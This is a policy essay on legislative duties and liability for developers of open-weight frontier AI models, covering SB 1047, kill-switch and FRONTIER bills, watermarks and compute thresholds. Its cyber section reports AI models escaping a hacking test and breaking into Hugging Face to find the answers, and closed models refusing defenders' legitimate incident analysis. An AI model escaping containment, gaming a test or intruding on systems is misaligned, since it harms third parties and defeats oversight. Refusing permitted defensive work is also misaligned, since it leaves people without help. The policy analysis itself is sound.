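Bengio and colleagues warn about the first problem, as do Wallace and colleagues, who advise developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues had already observed in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. If each developer compares its model with the latest release, the least careful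 developer sets the standard for everyone.

People who favour the narrower baseline point out that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally good one can be downloaded. They are right about a single developer deciding about a single model, but a duty binds every developer it covers, so a legislature should compare a world in which all of them comply with one in which none of them has to. In the example, a duty that removed the added danger from all twelve releases would prevent $48 million of harm a year, and it should be judged by that total rather than by the $4 million attached to each release.

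Developers beyond the law's reach reduce that benefit. Suppose a foreign lab would publish an equivalent of each model three months later. The duty then delays each $4 million of yearly harm by three months, a one-time saving of $1 million per release, or $12 million in total. This is presumably why Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need the support of even the Chinese government. A delay still has value if defenders use the time.

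There is also a simple repair for the problem of small steps. A model that is no more capable than one already available for download adds almost nothing, so it could escape the extra duty. A model that is slightly more capable should not, since slight differences are how the total grows. (Writing this into a statute is a separate problem.)

A third baseline is the closed version of the same model, which is the comparison needed to test for a tax on openness. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed release is safe, and both illegal resale and what happened to Hugging Face support this caution.

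### Defenders and attackers in cyber

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. They had escaped from the test, which OpenAI was running, through a previously unknown flaw. According to Kumari's *Decoded*, they started with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's system for processing uploads, then collected credentials and moved between groups of servers. They never found the answers, according to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*.

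Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI monitoring. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because it involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

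Hugging Face has since campaigned on the incident, which does show a real benefit of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a closed provider would struggle to tell legitimate searches for flaws from malicious ones. They meant that some attackers would get through, but the same difficulty can lock defenders out.

The incident is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. Reading an attacker's logs probably takes less ability than breaking in, and a model well behind the frontier was good enough. Closed developers can also relax their safeguards for known defenders. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such schemes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These would have helped a company more if it had joined before the attack than if it applied during it, and they would not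 have kept the data in-house. Because the attackers were closed models being tested by their developer, the incident is no evidence of how much danger open weights add.

AI may favour defenders because they can search their own software before anyone else sees it, and one fix protects everybody who installs it. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly foiled an attempt in 2025 to exploit a flaw. The main obstacle is speed. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders cannot let AI act as freely as attackers do, because an automatic fix may break the business it is meant to protect. He expects the threat to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

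That undermines an assumption behind the low 2024 estimate, that defenders would keep their advantage in tools and would invest in using them. Wide access probably favours attackers for the first months after a new ability appears, and may favour defenders later, once they have found and repaired the flaws it exposes. If so, it matters a great deal whether defenders get the ability first. A closed release to vetted defenders can give them a head start, and so can the months by which open models already trail closed ones. An open release at the frontier would give attackers the ability at the same time as defenders.

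### Defenders and attackers in biology

Biological defences can't be deployed as quickly as a software update, which can reach a million machines overnight. Amodei fears that attackers will have the advantage in biology, and thinks the best case for defence is a multi-year effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that finds attackers already have the advantage and suggests that AI could increase it.

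Sceptics argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to two studies from 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over an internet search in learning how to carry one out. They suggested that controls might be stronger at later steps in an attack. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, which works whether or not the attacker used a model.

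Those studies tested much weaker models. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Whether the models would provide such help remains uncertain. The tests used written questions and laboratory puzzles as proxies for the physical work of growing and handling a pathogen.

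The need for broad access is a weaker argument for openness in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has computers to defend, so no vetting scheme could reach all the defenders. But the people who develop vaccines or monitor outbreaks work mostly in institutions that a developer can identify, and it could offer them the full abilities of a closed model. Researchers in poorer countries might find it harder to get approval, which is a real drawback. Even so, open weights would add relatively little to biological defence and would remove the main control on misuse.

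### Threats that could justify an extra duty

The case for a duty is strongest in biology because the possible loss is so large, even though the direct evidence is thin. If a pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, the $3 million of extra testing in the earlier hypothetical example pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a pandemic by three in a million. Arithmetic like this can justify almost anything, so it should be used only alongside evidence of capability. OpenAI's High level is a sensible threshold. A duty should apply when a model, after the modifications a capable attacker could make, would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If a model below that level cannot reliably correct a laboratory protocol, there is little reason to believe that testing it would reduce the risk by even three in a million.

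For cyber, the threshold for an extra duty should be higher than what open models were doing in the autumn of 2026. Attackers were using them to exploit leaked passwords and neglected systems, and better security practice would stop most of that, whatever models are available. An extra duty becomes reasonable when a modified model can, with little expert help, break into well-maintained networks by finding unreported flaws. The two models that solved AISI's hardest test suggest that the frontier is at or near this point. The duty could be temporary, since its purpose would be to give defenders time, and any given ability becomes less dangerous as they repair the flaws it can find.

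The clearest evidence of added harm is for sexual images of real people, but this threat does not justify duties on frontier developers, because the models behind it are small enough to run on a phone and are already widespread. Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them. Phishing also provides little reason to impose duties on frontier developers, because the filters that catch fraudulent messages work whether a person or a machine wrote them.

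## Duties and liability after release

A threat may be serious enough to justify an extra duty that the developer of an open-weight model cannot perform. Duties to shut a model down, recall it, monitor its use, report incidents and watermark its output all depend on the developer still having some control over it. Lawmakers have tried several times to adapt such duties to open release. The best-documented attempt is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the legislature amended repeatedly and the governor vetoed.

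### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The version the California Legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

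An early draft of a California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely until they had made a "positive safety determination". That meant they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to one after other people modified it. A developer that released its weights could hardly do either, because it could not stop copies running on other people's computers or rule out what strangers might achieve with methods not yet invented.

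The California Legislature weakened this standard in two steps. A later draft substituted "reasonable assurance", which was still the standard when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the bill in July. The final text required "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model or derivative that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer thoroughly tests and publishes a model, which a stranger then makes dangerous with a new training method. Under the July wording, the attorney general could have argued that the harm itself proved the assurance worthless. Under the final wording, the attorney general would have had to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

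Earlier drafts, however, had a "limited duty exemption" for models whose developers could show that the models had no hazardous capability. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed dropping it, and the final bill doesn't contain it. The developer of a harmless open model above the thresholds would therefore have had the same duties as the developer of a dangerous one.

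The shutdown clause became much narrower as the bill was revised. The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and the operation of any copy or derivative "controlled by a developer". A developer that had published its weights and ran no service would have had nothing to switch off. For a developer that published its weights and also ran a service, a very small tax on openness remained because a shutdown would stop only the developer's own copies, though anyone who runs servers can already turn them off.

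The legislature's final text defines "derivative" to include unmodified copies and many altered ones, but the duties do not all cover the same derivatives.

| Duty in the final bill | Copies it covers |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | Those the developer controls |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The model and derivatives the developer controls |
| Protect against unauthorised access and unsafe modification | The model and derivatives the developer controls |
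| Take reasonable care to put safeguards against critical harm in place | The model and all derivatives, whoever holds them |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | The model and all derivatives, as far as "reasonably possible" |
| Withhold the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The model and all derivatives |

Open developers therefore still had to answer for safeguards on copies they did not control. Under the bill, they were judged on the care they took before release, which helps them, but the bill did not define care for a model whose refusals others can remove. If only monitoring and account checks count as appropriate safeguards, a careful developer would not publish its weights. One factor in judging care was whether a developer's safety protocol was inferior to those of developers of comparably powerful models. In 2024 most of those developers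 were closed, so an open developer risked being compared with companies that could monitor their users.

An open developer also could not have used a licence to shift liability for a violation to the people who use its model, because the bill voided any contract that did so. This stops a large company from pushing its responsibilities onto its customers, but it also stops a developer from shifting liability to a modifier who knowingly makes a model dangerous. The bill required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years. For published weights that could mean forever, which is awkward for a research collaboration that dissolves when its model is finished.

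SB 1047's definition of a derivative also seems to have contained a drafting error. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3×10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25, so the definition covered only fine-tuning between 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, gives the more natural reading, in which every fine-tuned copy remains a derivative until the fine-tuning passes the upper limit. A court might well have agreed, but the literal text excluded the cheapest and most likely dangerous modifications.

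Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, objected that providers of such a general technology would find it "difficult or impossible" to know what the bill required of them (Myrow 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*). His objection applies fairly well to the duties over derivatives, but not to the final shutdown clause, which was clear. Fei-Fei Li, another Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on models that somebody might later delete, but the bill as passed did not require developers to delete other people's copies.

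Some critics thought the bill was too weak. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about the "reasonable assurance" version, argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. The institute thought laboratories would otherwise focus on satisfying the attorney general and lose sight of whether their systems were safe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. His objection had little to do with openness.

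### The 2026 kill switch bill

The shutdown duty returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The announcement *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty on the developers of the most powerful systems. But the bill itself, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts.

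The bill covers cloud companies that earn enough from hosting someone else's open model, but not companies that only publish weights, however capable their models. It ties duties to control more closely than the early drafts of SB 1047 did.

The shutdown duty is a problem for a developer that earns $500 million from its own service and also publishes the weights. Such a developer must be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this to the copies it runs. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The duty to notify users of such an order applies only as far as practicable, but the duty to be able to shut down has no such qualifier. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, and could use the update to exclude copies that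 others run. It would be simpler to write "copies that the covered entity operates" into the bill.

That limit would barely weaken the bill in the cases that prompted it, because there the developer is running the model and can stop it. In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) quoted him warning that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests.

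When the developer does not run a copy of its model, whoever owns the machines is better placed to shut it down. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, but only if the customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a copy takes far less. A drafter could extend the duty to hosts that know they are running a particular dangerous model. This would cover many copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, but none on private machines. Hosts should not have to inspect every customer's work to find out whether they are running such a model.

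### Emergency orders and recall

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the same month. In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. The July text would have overridden many of those laws.

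Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's release, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

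The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It does not bind an unconnected person who downloaded the weights last month. The Secretary could make the developer stop distributing the model and close its own service, and might also be able to stop a hosting site that kept distributing it on the developer's behalf, but copies already on other people's machines would keep running.

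Once the weights are out, an open developer could easily comply with such an order, so it is not much of a tax on openness. But it also prevents much less harm than the same order against a closed model. This gives the Secretary a reason to act before publication, on weaker evidence than a closed model would require. The bill lets an order target particular "channels of access", so the Secretary could temporarily ban release of the weights while leaving a hosted service running.

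The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for not complying. Nobody can retrieve published copies, but a developer could still comply with a recall duty that used the Act's definition for AI systems, which covers measures "aiming to achieve" a system's return or disablement. It could do so by removing its downloads, asking known hosts to do the same, and publishing a warning and a safer replacement. A stricter duty would in effect require an open developer to keep its model unpublished.

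### Incident reports and monitoring

The July FRONTIER Act requires large developers to protect "nonpublic" weights against theft and tampering. Because of that one word, the duty ends once a developer deliberately publishes the weights, which shows how easily a drafter can adapt a duty to open release.

Under the bill, a developer must report any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Whether modifying an open model is unauthorised presumably depends on the licence. If the developer allows every modification, nothing that users do to the weights is reportable under this heading. If it forbids, say, training the model for weapons work, each breach it hears about may be reportable, even if nobody is harmed. A developer with a more careful licence therefore has more paperwork and more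 exposure to penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The sponsors may not have intended this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions access and exfiltration but not modification. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 according to Tam's *United States*, uses similar words but counts unauthorised modification only if it results in death or bodily injury. Congress could copy that condition or add "nonpublic" to the definition. Adding "nonpublic" is better because the definition would still cover a thief who has not yet hurt anyone.

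The bill also makes loss of control a reportable incident but does not define the term, which usually refers to a model escaping its operator's direction. A developer that releases open weights gives up control of the copies on purpose, so the bill should define loss of control to exclude deliberate publication.

A duty to report what it learns places very little burden on an open developer, because it learns very little, but the duty also provides little protection for the same reason. Some drafters might respond by adding a duty to monitor use. That duty should apply to each hosted service and fall on whoever runs it. To monitor copies outside its own service, an open developer would have to build in a program that reports back. Users could remove the program, and it would destroy the privacy that led many of them to choose an open model.

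Outsiders can supply some of the missing information. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a way to contact it, and would let the public report incidents to the government confidentially. The official in charge must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This makes sense for closed models, because the developer probably knows most. But the important report about an open model is likely to come from a host, a security firm or a victim, so the official should have to review credible reports from them too. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which Lau and colleagues describe, would create a voluntary reporting system. This burdens nobody, but it relies on people choosing to use it.

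The July bill also required the largest companies to undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations. If new information overturned an assessor's earlier finding that a model was acceptably safe, the developer would have seven days to describe its corrective actions. The developer of an open-weight model could only warn people, publish a corrected version and improve its next release, and the assessor might truthfully conclude that this was not enough. Requiring the assessor's opinion is reasonable, but a penalty should depend on whether the developer took the steps available to it.

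### Watermarks

California's watermarking statute, SB 942, covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the output that identifies it as AI-made, and provide a free tool for detecting it. If a company licenses its system to others, it must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working. The company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the disclosure.

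A closed developer can meet all of this by adding the mark on its own servers. An open developer can publish a model with software that adds the mark by default, but users can change that software. In the published code for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, deleting one line was enough to turn the mark off. A developer can also train a model so that the weights themselves produce the mark, which is harder to remove, although further training may still weaken it. Revocation is the requirement least suited to open release, because many open licences are irrevocable and revoking one does nothing to a copy whose owner is anonymous.

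The statute needs two changes to suit open models. An open developer should have to release the model with the best practical mark switched on and document how to detect it. Anyone who then offers the model to the public should have to keep the mark on. California has already taken a step in this direction. From January 2027, a site that offers models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that lacks the required disclosures. People who run a modified copy privately will still escape, and they include most of those with a reason to deceive, so a watermarking duty gives less protection from open models than its supporters may hope. SB 1047's traceability duty sensibly allowed for this by applying only "to the extent reasonably possible".

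### Who should pay for harm

Liability can cover harms that no continuing duty prevents, and it provides compensation for victims. A developer that knows it will have to pay for a disaster has a reason to be careful before release. The same reasoning applies to everyone else in the chain, so the law should place liability on whoever could have prevented the particular harm at the lowest cost.

If a model contains knowledge of how to make a pathogen when it is released, the developer is best placed to prevent the harm, because removing that knowledge once protects every copy. If a company trains a harmless model to break into networks, that company is best placed, because it could simply have refrained. A host is best placed to stop a customer who sends thousands of attack commands through its service. The hard case is a criminal with a private copy. The criminal is most to blame, but the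 threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone who has no money or whom the police cannot find. The only other party who could have prevented the harm is the developer, before release.

This is the strongest argument for strict liability on open developers, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written it into a model bill. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative. All frontier developers in the chain are "jointly and severally liable", so victims can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That developer can then recover the others' shares, in proportion to each one's contribution to the harm.

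Suppose a modified model does $500 million of damage. A court attributes 10% of it to the original developer and 90% to a second frontier developer that retrained the model and has only $5 million left. Under joint liability, the original developer pays $495 million. If each party pays only its own share, the original developer pays $50 million, the second developer pays its $5 million, and the victims lose $445 million. Neither result is attractive, and joint liability, though neutrally worded, falls harder on open developers. A closed developer can refuse a risky customer or require it to buy insurance, but an open developer doesn't know who its users are. One compromise would apply joint liability only to developers that skipped the required tests or ignored the results. If the developer had run the tests and acted on the results, victims would need another source of compensation, such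 as an industry fund.

A developer's duties and liability after release also depend on which modifications count as foreseeable. Removing refusals certainly counts, since OpenAI did that to gpt-oss before publishing it. But if a laboratory spent $100 million teaching a published model virology, the original developer could hardly have tested for that. Drafters could set the line near the attacker OpenAI imagined, and treat a modification as foreseeable if a skilled team could have made it with methods public at release and a small fraction of the original training cost. At 1%, the limit for a model that cost $300 million to train would be $3 million. The exact percentage is a guess, but any stated figure would let a developer know what to test. Under a standard of "reasonably foreseeable" alone, a jury would decide what the developer should have tested, already knowing what went wrong.

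The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, announced the bill's outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. The bill would divide responsibility differently. Hashim and colleagues describe a rule that makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in is a clear example of such an action. The rule would not obviously apply if a criminal directed a published model to attack a hospital, because the criminal would intend the result. Most of the danger that open weights add comes from deliberate misuse, so the rule would place little extra burden on open developers and would do little about that misuse. The difficult cases would be accidents with modified models. If a company's fine-tuning makes a model disregard its instructions,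 the draft needs to settle whether the company or the original developer is liable for what the model does next.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, or damage to private property, can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Companies, such as a bank hit by a cyberattack, cannot use the directive to claim for their own losses.

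The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. This protects hobbyists and many university projects, but probably not the main developers of open frontier models. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its models, and its licence restricts some commercial uses. It is also unsettled whether a bare file of weights counts as software, because the directive does not treat mere information as a product.

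The directive already ties liability for later changes to the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within its control. An open developer can publish a safety update but cannot install it on anybody else's machine, and a court should distinguish publishing an update from installing it.

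### When a modifier becomes the developer

Under the same directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer. A companion model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) uses a similar concept, "substantial alteration", which requires someone other than the developer to change the model materially. Most rules written specifically for frontier models are based on computing power instead.

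The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. SB 1047 set the threshold at 3×10^25 operations and $10 million. The July FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. This prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. But it also puts every modified version of a model already over the threshold over it too, so a two-person company that spent $500 adapting a published model could become a frontier developer.

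The bill is ambiguous about whether the small company counts as a frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model using the required computing power, and the small company itself used almost none. A court might therefore decide that the company is not a frontier developer. If the court decided otherwise, the company would be exempt from the duties reserved for large developers but would still have to publish a risk report and report incidents.

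Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst and former White House adviser, takes the simplest approach in a draft statute, which defines anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the resulting model. Other parts of a law can still exempt small developers from particular duties.

The rules differ widely in practice. Suppose someone has published a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, and three groups modify it.

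| Who modifies the model | Computing used | SB 1047 | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act, broad reading | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up adapts it to contracts | 10^22 | Not the developer | Not the developer | Developer | Developer |
| A criminal group trains it to hack | 10^22 | Not the developer | Not the developer | Developer | Developer |
| A laboratory continues its training for $50 million | 5×10^25 | Developer | Not the developer | Developer | Developer |

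No rule in the table separates the start-up from the criminals, because they use the same amount of computing. The EU result for the laboratory is also fragile, because it could depend on whether somebody else has published how much computing the original model took. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold instead, and the laboratory is well over it.

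Computing power is still useful as a first filter, since it is easy to measure and a large training run may well produce new abilities. But a law needs to allocate responsibility for harm based on what the modification did.

### Drafting rules

**Tie each duty to control.** A developer should have to stop, monitor and correct the copies it runs, and a host should have the same duties for the copies it runs. A statute could provide:

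> A developer shall maintain the ability to stop every copy of a covered model that it operates or that another person operates on its behalf. Any other person who offers a covered model as a service shall maintain the same ability for the copies that person operates. A developer does not control a copy solely because it created the model or published the weights.

Without the words "on its behalf", a company could move its service to a subsidiary and claim to control nothing. A developer that publishes its weights would still have duties over its own service. The rule provides no way to shut down private copies. This is a real loss of protection, but imposing a duty that nobody can perform would not make shutdown possible.

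**Replace continuing duties with acts that are possible before release.** The July FRONTIER Act already contains an example. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it has been selling as a service, and the change calls for a new risk assessment, it must publish a new report no later than the weights. A fuller version could provide:

> Before publishing the weights of a covered model, a developer shall test the model and its foreseeable modifications for critical harms, address any unreasonable risk it finds, publish the results and provide a contact for reports. If the developer later learns of a serious new danger, it shall, within 72 hours, stop distributing the affected version and warn the regulator, the public and every host it knows of. These steps satisfy the developer's duties to monitor, recall and maintain safeguards for copies it does not control.

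This costs an open developer more before release and much less afterwards. The extra testing is worth its cost only near the frontier, as in the earlier worked example, so the duty should apply only to capable models. The warning must not reveal how to exploit the danger, and a regulator may need to let the developer tell hosts first.

**Pass responsibility to whoever makes the dangerous change.** The rule should cover people who supply a modified model or use it on others, so that researchers can still remove a model's refusals in order to test it:

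> If a person materially increases a model's ability to cause a critical harm, or removes a safeguard against such harm, and then supplies the modified model or uses it outside testing, that person is its developer for harm resulting from the change. The original developer remains liable for dangers present at release and for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable modifications.

Under this wording, the start-up that adapts a model to contracts would take on no new responsibility, and the criminal group would become fully responsible. But nobody may ever find the criminals, which makes the second sentence important. It keeps the original developer responsible for carelessness before release, when the developer could still have withheld the weights.

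## Deciding which models are covered

Even a well-drafted duty can fail if it covers the wrong models. Too wide a definition makes developers of harmless open models pay for tests that find nothing, while too narrow a definition leaves out dangerous models. Legislators can choose among four triggers for coverage: the computing used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, what the model can do, and the publication of its weights.

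### The lines in current laws and bills

Most frontier AI laws start with training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which triggers heavier duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 and keeps its heaviest duties for large developers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines these as developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

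New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 also set its revenue threshold at $500 million. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies this would have covered, and cites DLA Piper analysts who thought the draft borrowed from all three states. A Utah bill with the same two figures as New York's died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

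The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses three tiers instead of the single revenue threshold. It adds up money over the preceding 36 months, including that of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
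| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, annual independent audit, registration |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier includes about five companies. These figures are from July, and by 29 November only a summary of Trahan's revision was public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

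### Training compute

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion fragments therefore uses 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European line. (Many large models use only some of their weights on each fragment, and only those count.)

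This figure is useful mainly because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. It is also the same whether or not they publish the weights.

The compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, however. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) knew of no research suggesting that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be dangerous. Most supporters of SB 1047 treated the figure as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning late in training and from using more computation to answer each question. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

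The same model does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power to answer, and a count of training operations leaves this out. This matters particularly for open models, because the developer of a closed model can limit how long it works on a customer's question, while anyone who has the weights can run the model for as long as they can pay for the machines.

It is also unclear which computing counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include training runs that failed and restarted, or the computing used to generate synthetic training data. If states answer differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers could also arrange their accounting to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to spend their time auditing training records.

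A compute threshold can miss much of the computation behind a distilled model. Suppose a teacher model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses 500 billion weights on each fragment of text. It writes a trillion fragments of worked answers, which takes about two operations per weight per fragment, or 10^24 in total. A student with 30 billion weights then trains on ten trillion fragments, including those answers, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total is 2.8 × 10^24, just over a quarter of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. This includes the work of writing the answers, which a recital to the EU's Act says should count, but not the teacher's own training.

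The FRONTIER Act's count leaves out the teacher as well, although the bill's emergency orders can reach models trained largely on another model's outputs.

Adding the teacher's operations to the student's would cover far too many models. If a hobbyist fine-tuned a small model on a thousand of Claude's answers, all of Claude's training operations would count toward that model. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the student in the example costs $2.8 million and would still not be covered.

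A fixed threshold will also eventually cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models grow past it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would divert a regulator's few experts from the most dangerous systems. Covering ordinary models would also create a tax on openness by requiring extra testing of open models like the weaker one in the earlier worked example.

### Revenue and spending

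Legislators use revenue tests to spare small companies, but these tests also spare a rich company that gives its model away. Suppose two labs each raise $3 billion and train equally capable models. One sells access and earns $800 million a year. The other publishes the weights, which it cannot recall, and earns $10 million a year from consulting. Under California's SB 53, only the first is a large developer and must publish a safety framework. The second must still file the reports required of every frontier developer.

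This is the reverse of a tax on openness, since the open developer faces a lighter burden although its release may do more harm. But not every open developer benefits. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, so Meta's advertising would make it a large developer even if it earned nothing from Llama. The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million test counts only revenue from the system itself, so Meta's advertising revenue would not count if it gave a model away. To be covered, a system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

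A model also tends to pose risks before it earns its developer much revenue. A new lab whose first model succeeds in March becomes a large developer under SB 53 the following January, by which time the weights may have been public for ten months.

A spending threshold avoids both problems. A developer pays for chips, electricity and engineers before release, and pays about the same whether it then sells access or publishes the weights. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. If each lab in the example spends half of what it raised, both exceed the $1 billion threshold.

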